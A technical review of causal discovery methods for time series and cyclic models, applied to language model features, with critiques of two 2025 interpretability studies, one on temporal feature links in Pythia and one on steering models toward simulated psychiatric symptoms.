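A Granger test with many features and lags has so many coefficients that the estimates become unreliable. The test also ignores links within a single time step. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) addresses both problems with an algorithm called PCMCI+, which relies on tests of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other.

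The algorithm first selects candidate causes for each variable. It starts with every variable at every lag up to a chosen maximum and discards those unrelated to the variable in question. It then retests each remaining candidate, conditioning on the strongest other candidate, then on the two strongest, and so on. If the recordings in the example above include h, two candidates for y(t) remain after the first round: h(t−2), with a correlation of 0.71, and x(t−1), with a correlation of 0.5. The next round removes x(t−1) because it is independent of y(t) given h(t−2).

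Next, PCMCI+ tests every surviving link more strictly, along with all possible links within a time step. When it tests a link from x to y, it controls for the candidate causes of both. This matters for variables that change slowly, such as temperatures, because two slow series can seem related when they are not. Controlling for these causes removes what each variable's past explains, so the test compares mainly what is new in each value. PCMCI+ also repeats the test while controlling for different sets of variables from the same time step.

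Finally, the algorithm gives the links a direction. Lagged links point from the earlier variable to the later one. Within a time step, PCMCI+ looks for two variables that are both linked to a third but not to each other. If the two are independent on their own but dependent once the third is taken into account, both arrows must point to the third. For example, if z is the sum of two independent numbers x and y, knowing x alone doesn't help predict y, but if z is 10 and x is 3, y must be 7. Other rules use these arrows to orient more links, though some may remain without a direction.

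Runge published a correction in October 2026 because the original selection step could stop too early and keep unnecessary candidates. Rerunning the simulations with the corrected algorithm hardly changed the results. In the standard test, with five variables, 500 time steps and strong dependence of each variable on its own past, the corrected algorithm found 66% of the lagged links and 87% of the links within a time step. It falsely reported a link in fewer than 1% of the cases where none existed. The simulations satisfied the algorithm's assumptions, so these results are a best case for neural networks.

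#### Which loops it can represent

PCMCI+ estimates an unrolled graph, so it can represent lagged feedback, including a feature's influence on its own later values. Runge points out that merging the time steps of such a graph can produce a loop, and that methods that require a loop-free summary graph would fail in that case.

PCMCI+ allows no loops within a single time step. This is harmless if each time step is one update of a recurrent network, but more of a problem for a language model if each time step is a token and each feature has one node for all layers. Two features can then form a loop at lag 0, as in the previous section, but PCMCI+ can draw only one lag-0 link between them, and that link can point in at most one direction.

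### Combining several datasets

A language model's activations come from many separate texts, which differ in topic, length and style. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) extends PCMCI+ to varied collections of time series. Researchers have since used the extended algorithm, J-PCMCI+, on features of a language model.

Günther and colleagues use the flow of several rivers as an example. Each river's catchment has its own altitude, which stays constant over time, and the same large-scale weather affects all the catchments. They call such outside influences contexts. An unrecorded context could create false links between the variables of interest.

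J-PCMCI+ replaces the missing contexts with two labels, one for the dataset and one for the time step. Taking the dataset label into account means comparing values within a dataset, where altitude cannot vary. Taking the time label into account means comparing different rivers at the same moment, when they all have the same weather. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Select lagged candidate causes, as in PCMCI+.
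2. Test for links from the recorded contexts to the variables of interest.
3. Test for links from the two labels to those variables, given the contexts found in step 2.
4. Test for links among the variables of interest, given everything found so far, and determine their directions.

The contexts and the labels need separate steps because the dataset label fully determines a context such as altitude. Testing them together would therefore make altitude seem irrelevant.

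For a language model, the dataset label can account for anything constant throughout a text, such as its language, and the time label can account for anything that happens at the same token position in every text. Neither accounts for a hidden feature that varies with the particular words of each text. Günther and colleagues state that J-PCMCI+ cannot handle such hidden variables, so it would still draw the false arrow from x to y in the hidden-feature example. Another variant, LPCMCI, allows for hidden common causes, according to the review *Causality for Earth Science* (2024).

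J-PCMCI+ also assumes there are no loops within a time step. Günther and colleagues expect that its guarantees would extend to such loops but do not prove it. Even without loops, the guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many datasets and time steps.

### Graphs from settled states

Some recordings have no time steps. A deep equilibrium model has one internal state per input, and a researcher may record only the final state of a recurrent network that settles. In both cases, the researcher cannot use the order of events to infer the direction of an arrow in the graph, and cannot unroll loops over time.

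#### The linear method

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, describe a procedure that combines several experiments to find a linear model, which may contain loops and hidden common causes. The model is

x = Bx + e

where x now stands for the list of all variables, e for the list of disturbances from outside, and B for a table of direct effects. Hidden common causes appear as correlations between the disturbances. The equilibrium is

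x = (I − B)⁻¹e

where I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two features, this gives the same formulas as in the previous section, with 1 − ab in the denominator. The authors' earlier poster, *Causal Discovery for Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (2010), derives it from a process that repeats x(t) = Bx(t−1) + e with the disturbances held constant. They change only from one run to the next.

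Recordings without interventions aren't enough to estimate the model. For two features x and y, they provide two variances and one covariance, but the model has five unknowns: the direct effects a (of y on x) and b (of x on y), the variances of two disturbances, and the covariance between those disturbances. Experiments supply the missing information. If the experimenter sets x to random values, x no longer depends on y or on any hidden cause, so the slope of y against x is b. Setting y to random values gives a in the same way.

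With more features, one can also affect another indirectly. Suppose an experimenter sets x1 and x2 independently at random and finds that x1 changes x3 by 0.3 per unit and x2 changes x3 by 0.5 per unit. Suppose a second experiment sets only x1 and shows that it changes x2 by 0.4 per unit. The total effect of x1 on x3 must then be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. The procedure collects many such equations, solves them for all the total effects, and calculates the direct effects from those.

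The companion paper *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012), by the same three authors, specifies which experiments suffice to identify the model. For every ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment must set the first and record the second without setting it. If any pair lacks such an experiment, two different models can fit all the data.

This takes few experiments because each can set many variables at once. The experimenter sets each variable in exactly half of the experiments and never uses the same half for two variables. For any two variables, some experiment then sets one and not the other. With this design, four experiments can cover 6 variables, six can cover 20, and ten can cover 252. A dozen features of a neural network would need six experiments, each setting about half of the features.

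The method has some limits that matter for networks:

- It can't detect a feature's direct effect on itself, because such effects don't show in the equilibrium. Full and half-size updates, for example, have the same equilibrium.
- It requires that the effects around a loop do not multiply to exactly 1, but it does not require that the network settles. The diverging loops from the previous section meet this condition.
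- It assumes that setting a variable cuts it off from its causes, whereas activation steering usually adds to a feature and leaves its causes in place. The forerunner of the method, by Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines (2010), in *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables*, also accepts "soft" interventions, which influence a variable without cutting it off.
- It is linear, and most neural networks are not.

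#### Non-linear loops and σ-separation

Algorithms based on conditional independence need a rule, usually d-separation, that connects the graph to the tests. Conditioning on z blocks a path x → z → y or x ← z → y. A path x → z ← y is already blocked, and conditioning on z opens it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the variables conditioned on.

The d-separation rule can fail when a graph has loops and the equations are non-linear. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) gives an example with four variables in a ring, x1 → x2 → x3 → x4 → x1. Each variable equals tanh(0.9 × the previous variable + 0.5) plus independent noise. The two paths between x1 and x3 go through x2 and x4, so d-separation implies that x1 and x3 are independent given x2 and x4, but they are not.

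The reason lies in how disturbances translate into equilibria. The probability density of an equilibrium is the density of the four disturbances that produce it, multiplied by

1 − s1·s2·s3·s4

Here s1 is the slope of the arrow from x1 to x2, the change in x2 per unit change in x1, and the other slopes are defined the same way. Because tanh flattens out, s1 depends on the value of x1 and s3 on the value of x3. The product therefore makes x1 and x3 dependent even when x2 and x4 are fixed. In a linear model all the slopes are constant, so the factor is constant too and d-separation works.

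Forré and Mooij use a more cautious rule called σ-separation. Taking z into account blocks a path x → z → y or x ← z → y only if the path follows an arrow from z to a variable that does not influence z in return. Inside a loop every variable influences every other, so the rule blocks no path in the ring of four and implies no false independence. In a graph without loops, the two rules are identical.

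Their algorithm adapts an existing approach that treats causal discovery as an optimisation problem. It tests all pairs of variables for conditional independence, weights each result by the strength of the evidence, and searches for the graph that conflicts least with the results. The earlier *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) also takes independence results as input, but uses d-separation to read independences from the graph. It acknowledges that, for graphs with loops, this was known to be justified only for linear models with normally distributed noise.

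Forré and Mooij tested the algorithm on 300 simulated models with five recorded variables and two hidden common causes. They intervened on up to five variables, setting one at a time, and drew 10,000 samples per model and intervention. The algorithm recovered more of the arrows as the number of interventions increased. They kept to five variables because of the computation required, but one might want dozens of features in a graph of a language model.

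Forré and Mooij also restricted the simulated equations so that each model had a unique equilibrium. For tanh units, this is guaranteed if the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to less than 1. The previous section's tanh network with three equilibria breaks this condition. A recurrent network that uses several stable states as memory would therefore fall outside the setting in which they tested their method. More recent work on loops with hidden common causes includes *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) and *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026).

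### How well activations fit the assumptions

PCMCI+ assumes no hidden common causes. For a graph of a few features in a language model, this is almost certainly false, since all the features respond to the same text and the graph leaves out most of the network. Recording more features helps but requires more tests and more data. PCMCI+ also assumes no measurement error. If h is a common cause of x and y and an SAE captures it only roughly, conditioning on the SAE's feature for h removes only part of the false link between x and y.

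Faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. It fails when two effects cancel. If x raises y by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through z, x and y seem unrelated, and an algorithm may delete the real arrow from x to y. Cancellation is usually unlikely in nature, but it is more plausible in a trained network, where later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones.

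Exact copies also violate faithfulness. In the first section's example, x = z and y = x + 2z, so x does not vary once z is known. This makes x and y independent given z, so an algorithm that relies on independence tests could delete the arrow from x to y even though it is real. Features that are nearly functions of each other cause a milder version of this problem.

Stationarity means that the same equations and statistics apply at every time step. A recurrent network uses the same weights throughout, but the statistics of its activity can still change during a task, as they did in the decision network. In a language model, later tokens have more context than earlier ones. If the layers of an ordinary transformer are treated as time steps, even the equations change from step to step. PCMCI+ also needs a maximum lag at least as long as the longest real one, and attention can reach back to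 any earlier token in the model's context.

Independent noise is perhaps the strangest assumption to make about a neural network. Unless the network samples its output or has some other source of randomness, the input determines every activation. The "noise" in a fitted equation is then whatever the researcher left out, such as other features, parts of the text and the SAE's errors. The same omissions can affect several features, so there is little reason to expect the noise terms to be independent. Sampling adds real randomness when a language model writes text, but it enters through the chosen token, which influences many features together.

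Researchers can create independent noise by adding a separate random push to each feature at every step. In the two-feature loop with constant inputs, pushes with variance 1 would recreate the conditions under which the Granger test found both arrows. Recording the pushes also helps identify false arrows. In the hidden-feature example, x still predicts y after researchers add pushes to x, but the pushes do not predict y, so the arrow from x to y is false. The pushes must be large enough to measure but small enough to keep the network close to the states it normally visits.

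## Can causal links between a language model's features be learned from token to token?

A standard SAE encodes each token's activations separately, so it doesn't describe how a feature at one token relates to features at later tokens. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learn the features and the links between them at the same time. Their method comes from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover hidden causal variables from measurements that mix them, and to prove when this is possible. They applied it mainly to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and describe the links they found as causal.

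### The model

Let x(t) be the activation vector at token t in one layer of the language model, and z(t) the list of feature strengths at that token. The model has two equations:

x(t) = A·z(t)

z(t) = M·z(t) + B1·z(t−1) + B2·z(t−2) + … + BL·z(t−L) + e(t)

Each column of A is the direction of one feature, as in an SAE. M contains the strengths of the links between features at the same token. B1 contains the strengths of the links with a lag of one token, and so on up to the longest lag L, which is 20 in the main experiments. The noise e(t) is the part of each feature that the links do not explain. The same matrices apply at every token of every text.

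M must be free of loops. Song and colleagues ensure this by making M strictly triangular, which means the features have a fixed order and links within a token can run in only one direction along it. The model therefore assumes there is no mutual influence between features within a token, and could not detect it from any data. The B matrices have no such restriction, so the summary graph can contain loops, but only across tokens.

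### What the training minimises

Training adjusts A, M, the B matrices and an encoder that computes z from x. The loss has three terms:

loss = reconstruction error + α × size of the noise + β × size of the links

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the activations and A·z, as in an SAE. The second term sums the absolute values of the noise, which is what remains of each feature after subtracting what M and the B matrices predict for it. The third term sums the absolute values of all entries in M and the B matrices, to discourage unnecessary links.

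Song and colleagues use absolute values for the noise because this corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Earlier methods assumed normally distributed noise. Rotating independent normal variables of equal variance does not change their joint distribution, so in a linear model one could not tell from the recordings which noise belongs to which feature.

The second term of the loss produces the links, because a link reduces the loss if it makes a feature more predictable. This is close to Granger's criterion applied to thousands of features at once, and hidden common causes can produce false links in the same way. No term in the loss measures how well the links predict the effects of interventions.

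### What the recordings leave undetermined

The paper's main theorem concerns two versions of the model that produce the same activations. It has four conditions:

- the noise terms are independent of each other and over time;
- the columns of A are linearly independent, and the matrix for the longest lag is invertible;
- the process is stable, so that feature values do not grow without limit;
- at most one noise term is normally distributed.

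The proof first shows that the covariances of the activations determine both how past activations predict present ones and the covariance of the remainder, the part that past activations do not predict. Because the noise is not normally distributed, one can then separate this remainder into independent noise terms, which are identifiable up to order and sign.

The features are not. For any invertible matrix S, one can replace A by A·S, each B by B·S and I − M by (I − M)·S, and the activations stay the same. The new features are mixtures of the old ones. A small example has two features, a and b:

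a(t) = 0.5·a(t−1) + e1

b(t) = 0.5·b(t−1) + 0.4·a(t) + e2

Now define c = b − 0.4·a and use it in place of b. Substitution gives

c(t) = 0.5·c(t−1) + 0.2·a(t−1) + e2

The direction paired with a also changes to make up for the part of a that c leaves out. Both models then produce identical activations at every token, but only the model with a and b has a link within a token.

| | Features a and b | Features a and c |
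|---|---|---|
| Links within a token | 1 | 0 |
| Lagged links | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of all link strengths | 1.4 | 1.2 |

#### Extra conditions on sparsity

Song and colleagues add conditions to narrow this ambiguity. The stricter one requires every feature that influences others at the same token to have at least one target that no other feature influences at that token. They conclude that if the estimated M must also be sparse, the features are identifiable up to order and scale. The looser condition requires the features to fall into groups, with same-token links only inside each group. Features can then mix with others in their group but not with those in other groups.

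The stricter result seems to be wrong as stated. The model with a and b meets its condition, since a has one target and b has none, but the model with a and c fits equally well and has a sparser M. The same construction works for any M, because choosing S as the inverse of I − M removes every link within a token. The proof assumes that mixing features can only add entries, but the 1s on the diagonal of I − M can cancel existing entries. The example doesn't contradict the looser result, because a and b belong to one group.

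Sparsity in the lagged links can help, and Song and colleagues note that similar results hold for the B matrices. The model with a and b has fewer lagged links, so counting those links would favour it. But their training penalises the total strength of both kinds of link, and in this example that total is lower for the model with a and c.

The theorem also doesn't cover the paper's main experiment. It requires the columns of A to be linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more features than activation coordinates. The main experiment uses 3,072 features, but Pythia-160m has only 768 coordinates. A second version, trained with 768 features, does meet this limit. The theorem also requires the matrix for the longest lag to be invertible, which is strange because it means that every feature has some link at a distance of exactly 20 tokens.

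An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that the features are identifiable up to order and scale, based on a theorem for non-linear models in *On the Identification of Temporal Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The conference version explains why this argument fails. With n features and k connections between features at the same token, the proof needs n + k independent equations, but a linear model gives at most n, so the proof fails if there is even one such connection.

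### Tests on synthetic data

The first test used three features with known links. Song and colleagues mixed the features with a random matrix, trained on about 51 million samples, and found that the estimated B and M closely matched the true ones.

The simulation was easier than real text in one respect, because it had only two time steps and the features at the first step came from a uniform distribution with no links between them. If those starting values were independent, the first step alone contains enough information to find the feature directions. Running text has no such step. The simulated process also breaks the theorem's stability condition, because with these matrices the feature values would eventually grow by about 18% per step. So the test shows that the method can work, but it does not confirm the theorem.

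The second test measured how the method scales. Song and colleagues simulated up to 1,024 features, with 10% of the possible lagged links present and a chain of links within each token. They matched each true feature with a recovered one and found an average correlation of about 0.9. Training time grew in proportion to the number of features. The non-linear method by Li and colleagues ran out of memory above 200 features, and another method, iCITRIS, did not get beyond 16 features.

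The difference comes from the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Non-linear methods have to recompute it throughout training. Song and colleagues estimate that one such computation takes about ten seconds at several thousand dimensions, and that training needs millions of them. One million would take almost four months. In a linear model, the derivatives are the entries of M and the B matrices.

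This is an advance in scale, but the score measures how well the method recovers features, not the links between them. In the example with a, b and c, a researcher who recovered a and c instead of a and b would score 0.97 (with noise of variance 1) but miss the only link within a token.

#### The case for a linear model

Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are non-linear. They defend using a linear model by arguing that many successful interpretability methods also rely on linear approximations, that linear models are easier to understand, and that such approximations capture much of the variance in particular contexts. Their stronger argument is practical. They say that no existing non-linear method can handle thousands of features, and that a simple model is a reasonable place to start.

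A fixed B matrix is still a poor description of attention. B5 applies the same strengths to whatever token is five positions back, whereas an attention head weights tokens by their content. For instance, a pronoun might depend on the most recent name, which could be three tokens back in one sentence and fifteen in another.

### Tests on real text

To test whether the method finds a known relation, Song and colleagues chose three kinds of text with obvious patterns. In legal documents, "APPEALS" near the start often leads to "AFFIRMED" at the end. In emails, a row of dashes precedes words such as "Subject" or "Thanks", and in XML files, a label for the text encoding precedes certain tags. For each pattern, they looked for the pair of features that responded to it but not to contrasting texts, then divided the strength of the link between the two features by the standard deviation of all entries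 in the matrix. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE, then fitted a regression to predict later features from earlier ones.

| Text | SAE and regression | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The gap is large, but the score depends as much on the other entries as on the link, so a method that makes most entries tiny will score well even if it doesn't make the link any stronger. Since the patterns are in the texts, the test can show only that the method detects a regularity of the text, not that the language model uses one feature to compute the other.

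They also tested the features on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. These tests don't measure links between features, so they expected the features to score as well as those of ordinary SAEs but no better. The results matched this expectation.

| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | 0.0110 | 0.0097 | 0.0108 |
| Accuracy when a few features predict a concept | 0.6555 | 0.7141 | 0.6736 |
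| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0141 | 0.0280 | 0.0139 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.6791 | 0.6822 | 0.6883 |

Absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a more general one that should also be active. An appendix lists the same four scores for a simplified variant that has links only within tokens, applied to another language model, Gemma 2 2B. It is therefore unclear whether the full model, with its lagged links, produced them.

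#### The links in Pythia

For the main experiment, Song and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They kept the largest entry across the 20 lags for each pair of features, selected the strongest links, and labelled the features based on the tokens that activated them.

| From | To | Lag | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official terms ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | 1–20 | 0.99 |
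| Nationalities ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | 1–20 | 0.81 |
| Official terms | Adjectives in formal usage | 1–20 | 0.74 |
| Volume number in a legal citation | Volume number and series | 0 | 0.23 |
| Signs of code formatting | Content of formatted code | 0 | 0.16 |
| Month | Full date | 0 | 0.02 |

They also fitted links between 2,034 features from an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One link ran from function definitions in code to variable definitions. In another trial, with lags of up to 100 tokens, they found links such as one from "seek" to "opportunity".

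The labels are less stable than they appear in the table. Feature 1657 stands for official terms here, but in another list in the paper it stands for tags such as "!DOCTYPE". Feature 2592 is variously labelled as a court's location, "research", "magazine" and "module". Song and colleagues say that interpretations may vary between cases, but when two features each have several meanings, a link between them is hard to interpret as a link between two concepts.

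If the numbers refer to the same features throughout, the published lists also contain two loops. Feature 1657 has a lagged link to feature 1124, which has a lagged link back. Feature 2341 has a same-token link to feature 1856, which has a lagged link back. The paper doesn't discuss either loop.

The direction of the links within a token deserves particular caution. All eight within-token links that the paper lists with a source and a target run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one. A triangular M would produce this pattern, because it allows only one direction for each pair. But under the paper's equations, a lower-triangular M should produce links from lower to higher numbers, so either the lists reverse the arrows or the code uses the opposite convention. Either way, training could not compare the two directions for a given pair of numbered features.

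### What happens if someone changes the earlier feature?

In a structural causal model, a link of 0.81 from the nationality feature to the noun feature means that raising the nationality feature by 1 at one token would raise the noun feature by 0.81 at a later token. But in a transformer reading a fixed text, this intervention would not change the noun feature.

Suppose both features belong to layer 5. The layer computes its vector for a token from layer 4's vectors for that token and earlier ones, never from its own output for an earlier token. Attention carries that output to later tokens only in layer 6 and above, so changing layer 5's output at "Japanese" can affect the next word's vectors in those layers, but not in layer 5. This holds for every lag and every pair of features, so every non-zero entry in the B matrices is a wrong prediction about the network.

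The link can still summarize recordings well, because the two features have common causes. Layer 5 uses layer 4's information about the word "Japanese" to compute the nationality feature at that word and, through attention, to help compute the noun feature at the next word. Even without attention, the noun feature could follow the nationality feature, because nouns often follow nationalities in English and each feature could respond to its own word. The hidden-feature example in the previous section has the same structure, except that here the architecture rules out a direct link.

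Two observations by Song and colleagues fit this explanation. First, they report that the link from nationalities to nouns is about equally strong across the whole window of 20 tokens, and conclude that such relations can act over a wide and uncertain distance. But a noun usually comes right after its adjective, so a link that is about as strong at 20 tokens suggests that both features are common in the same kind of text. Second, they note that strongly linked features tend to be active in very similar contexts.

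The links within a token have a similar problem. All features at one token and layer are read from the same vector. Adding the direction for "month" to that vector starts no further computation in that layer that could raise "full date". The encoder's output might change for both features if their directions overlap, but the overlap is a property of the dictionary. Song and colleagues introduce these links to capture logical relations such as co-occurrence and mutual exclusion, which is a better description than "causal".

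Replacing "Japanese" with another word in the text changes the lower layers, and so can change the noun feature in layer 5. This would show that the word matters, but not that the nationality feature does. Feedback through text that the language model generates could also connect features within a layer, but the fitted links do not measure this feedback because the training texts were fixed.

Song and colleagues did not test any link by intervention. In an experiment on "steering vectors", they compared the features of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" and found that the differences within a category had an average correlation above 0.86, but they did not add the vectors to a running model. They criticise earlier work on feature circuits for relying mainly on correlations, and the same criticism applies to their own links.

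A non-linear version of the method would have the same error if all its features came from one layer. The remedy is to record at least two layers and allow arrows only from lower-layer features to higher-layer features, at the same token or later tokens. An experimenter could then change a lower-layer feature and measure whether the higher-layer feature changes. Song and colleagues mention relations across layers as future work.

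## What was found when a cyclic causal model was fitted to a language model's features?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, changed features to see whether others responded, which Song and colleagues did not do. Lee and Hwang's team pushed a language model towards anger, guilt and other symptoms of mental disorder, had it answer questions about itself over many rounds, and fitted a causal model with loops to the features they measured. They concluded that the language model encodes a cyclic SCM of these symptoms, and that the SCM's loops can trap the language model in a distressed state.

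The study has two versions. The first, from April 2025, used one language model, Gemma-2-27B. The revised version used twelve models and a somewhat different task.

### Symptoms that cause each other

The network theory of mental disorders, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom set out in 2017, holds that symptoms occur together because they cause each other, rather than because an underlying disorder causes them all in the way that an infection causes both a fever and a cough. For example, criticism might make someone feel guilty, guilt might lower their mood, a low mood might make them feel hopeless, and hopelessness might deepen the guilt. This loop can continue after the criticism has stopped. On this theory, having a disorder means being stuck in such a loop, and a diagnosis like depression refers to a group of closely linked symptoms.

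Borsboom co-wrote the study. The theory suits language models because it requires only variables that repeatedly influence each other, not a brain or feelings. Lee and colleagues define a symptom in an AI system as a distinct, dysfunctional pattern of thought or behaviour that appears in many contexts, and they do not claim that language models feel distress.

The researchers started with the symptoms of depression, anxiety and mania, and removed those that cannot apply to an AI system, such as disturbed sleep, or that are normal in one, such as a lack of emotion. This left 14 symptoms for the first version: pessimism, guilt, depressed mood, anhedonia (loss of interest), avoidance, anxiety, catastrophic thinking, irritability, aggression, anger, impulsivity, risk-seeking, grandiosity and manic mood.

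In the causal model, each symptom is a variable, each round of questions is a time step, and the experimenter's push is an exogenous variable. "Cyclic" here refers only to positive feedback loops, in which symptoms strengthen each other. If the theory applies, the effect of a push on one symptom should spread to others, and the symptoms should persist after the push ends.

### An autoencoder trained on labelled sentences

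An ordinary SAE learns its features without labels, so it may not have one for guilt. Lee and colleagues therefore built a supervised version. It takes the activations at layer 10 of the language model, averages them over the tokens of a sentence, and computes

strengths = ReLU(average activation × encoder weights)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as in an ordinary SAE, from a dictionary with eight times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions.

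The new part is a classifier. Each symptom gets its own entry in the dictionary, and training adjusts that entry so that its strength predicts whether the sentence expresses the symptom. The loss adds up three terms:

loss = reconstruction error + classification error + penalty on the strengths

Because the same entry must both signal guilt and help reconstruct the activations of guilty sentences, its direction should capture something those sentences have in common.

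GPT-4o mini wrote the training sentences, and the larger GPT-4o checked them and added any missing labels. The collection also included sentences that deny a symptom or merely describe it, and these had no symptom label. They matter for the main experiment because the anger feature should respond to "I feel anger" but not to "I don't have anger".

On average, the features detected 87% of the sentences that expressed their symptom and stayed at zero for 99% of the others. On a separate set of sentences, the correlation between a feature's strength and the intensity of the symptom ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

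The detection rates are less impressive than they seem. Lee and colleagues calculated them on all the sentences, including the training data, and many of the labels overlapped. Only 29% of sentences labeled "anxiety" had no other label, compared with 37% for catastrophic thinking and 80% for aggression. A sentence labeled with both anxiety and catastrophic thinking counts as a success when both features respond, so a high score doesn't show that the anxiety feature responds to anxiety itself rather than to the thoughts that usually come with it.

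### Pushing a feature

To push a feature, Lee and colleagues added its direction to the activations at layer 10 for every token that the model generated:

new activation = activation + λ × (length of activation / length of direction) × direction

The number λ sets the strength of the push. The main experiment in the first version uses λ = 0.5, which makes the added vector half as long as the activation. This is a large push. If the two vectors are perpendicular, it turns the activation by about 27 degrees.

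In a preliminary test, Lee and colleagues asked the model 22 questions at nine steering strengths from 0 to 0.8. Stronger steering towards a symptom made the answers express it more intensely, and the corresponding feature measured higher. This is good evidence that the directions affect what the model writes. However, the selection of features was favourable, because the analysis left out features the autoencoder had learned for unstable self-image, perfectionism and binary thinking, which steered relatively poorly.

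### A model that reads its own answers

In the first version, the model answered 22 questions separately at each step. Eight were general, such as "What are your emotions now?", and fourteen asked about a symptom directly, such as "Do you have guilt?" After the first step, the prompt for each question also included the other 21 questions with the model's answers from the previous step, in random order. Lee and colleagues left out the previous answer to the same question so that the model could not copy it.

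They did ten runs for each symptom and ten without steering. In each steered run, they steered one symptom during steps 1–50, but only while the model answered the general questions, not the direct ones. The run then continued without steering to step 100. A feature's value at a step was its highest strength in any of the 22 answers.

The revised task has 30 questions and 50 steps. The model answers each question from its answers to the other 29 at the previous step, and the steering stops after step 25.

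| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1 | 12 |
| Symptom features | 14 | 12 |
| Questions per step | 22 | 30 |
| Steps with steering | 1–50 | 1–25 |
| Steps without steering | 51–100 | 26–50 |
| Resampled datasets for the graph | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share in which a link had to appear | 75% | 70% |
| Fitted equations | Second-degree polynomials | Small neural networks |

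#### Spread and persistence

In the first version, the features generally stayed inactive without steering. When one feature was steered, it often rose quickly and levelled off, and the other features generally rose too. After step 50, the steered feature fell but often settled above zero, while the others mostly stayed level.

One published run with steering towards anger illustrates the spread. Within eight steps, the model went from answering yes to none of the fourteen direct questions to answering yes to all of them, counting "sometimes" as a yes.

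| Step | Symptoms the model said it had, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 8 | 14 |

At step 1, the steered model's general answers were already full of complaints about injustice, but it denied every symptom when asked directly. At step 2, with those complaints in the prompt, it said it felt anger and that things would always be this way. By step 16, it was writing that others had stolen its voice. After the steering ended, its answers became more fluent but were still about the stolen voice.

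#### Resistance to correction

At step 101, Lee and colleagues added one of four instructions to every question. In the first they promised the model a reward for purely positive thoughts, and in the second they threatened punishment for negative ones. In the third they told it to forget the previous discussion, and in the fourth to act as a normal AI without negative thoughts. Feature strength was measured on a scale where 1 is a feature's maximum in the training data. When the average strength at step 100 was above 0.1, none of the instructions brought it back to near zero. Higher values at step 100 tended to be followed by higher values at step 101.

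The revised version also found resistance to corrective instructions. This is weaker evidence of a trap than it sounds, because telling a model to forget a discussion does not delete it from the prompt. The prompt still contained a page of the model's own distressed answers. A natural comparison is to give the same instruction after removing those answers.

### Fitting the causal model

Lee and colleagues estimated the graph with J-PCMCI+, the algorithm for combining several time series datasets. In the first version, they treated the runs with steering towards each symptom as a separate dataset. The model had 28 variables, namely the 14 features and 14 switches that recorded which feature they were steering. They also restricted the possible arrows in advance:

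- a switch could affect only its own feature, at the same step;
- a feature could affect features only at the next step.

The restriction on the features suits the task because only the answers from the previous step carry over. The restriction also confines loops to the summary graph, so the fitted model always has exactly one solution.

The restriction on the switches is harder to defend. Steering towards anger might also make the same answers more irritable, but the model has no arrow from the anger switch to irritability. If the graph has an arrow from anger to irritability, that arrow can absorb the missing effect and look stronger than it is, because the steering stays constant from step to step and past anger is a good indicator of the steering. Lee and colleagues justify the restriction with the preliminary test, in which steering a feature was positively related to that feature alone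 after they controlled for the others.

To check that the links were stable, Lee and colleagues repeated the estimate on 200 resampled datasets, each with two randomly drawn runs per steered symptom, and kept the links that appeared in at least 75% of them. This removes links that depend on a few unusual runs, but not false links from a hidden common cause. They assume that the features have no hidden common causes, and call this a strong assumption that is often difficult to justify.

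They then fitted an equation for each feature:

feature at step t = f(its direct causes at step t−1, its switch at step t) + noise

In the first version, f was a polynomial with squares and products of the causes. The revision used small neural networks.

#### Results of the first version

The fitted graph of the features contained many loops. Features closer together in the graph were more strongly correlated, and steering the more central ones had a larger effect on the average of all features. These results are partly circular, since the graph came from the same runs as the correlations and the effects.

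Lee and colleagues tested the equations more rigorously by fitting them to nine of the ten runs and predicting the tenth, repeating this with random splits. The average R² was 0.55, so the equations explained about 55% of the variance in the held-out feature values. But the graph came from all ten runs, and the held-out run had the same steering as the others. The result therefore shows that the equations work for a repeat of the same experiment, not that they predict a new one.

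It is also unclear how much the arrows between different features contribute to the R² of 0.55. Each prediction started from the true values at the previous step, and features that settle down are easy to predict from their own past. To find out, one would need to compare 0.55 with the R² of a model in which each feature depends only on its own previous value and its switch.

In a harder test, Lee and colleagues ran the fitted model by itself for 100 steps, turning the steering switches off after step 50. The average correlation between the simulated and real runs was 0.59. The simulated features also spread and then persisted after the steering stopped. This persistence is informative because the fit used only steps 1–50, before steering ended. However, the correlation covers all 100 steps, so it does not show how well the model predicted the second half. For irritability, the simulated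 effect of steering differed substantially from the real one.

#### Results of the revised version

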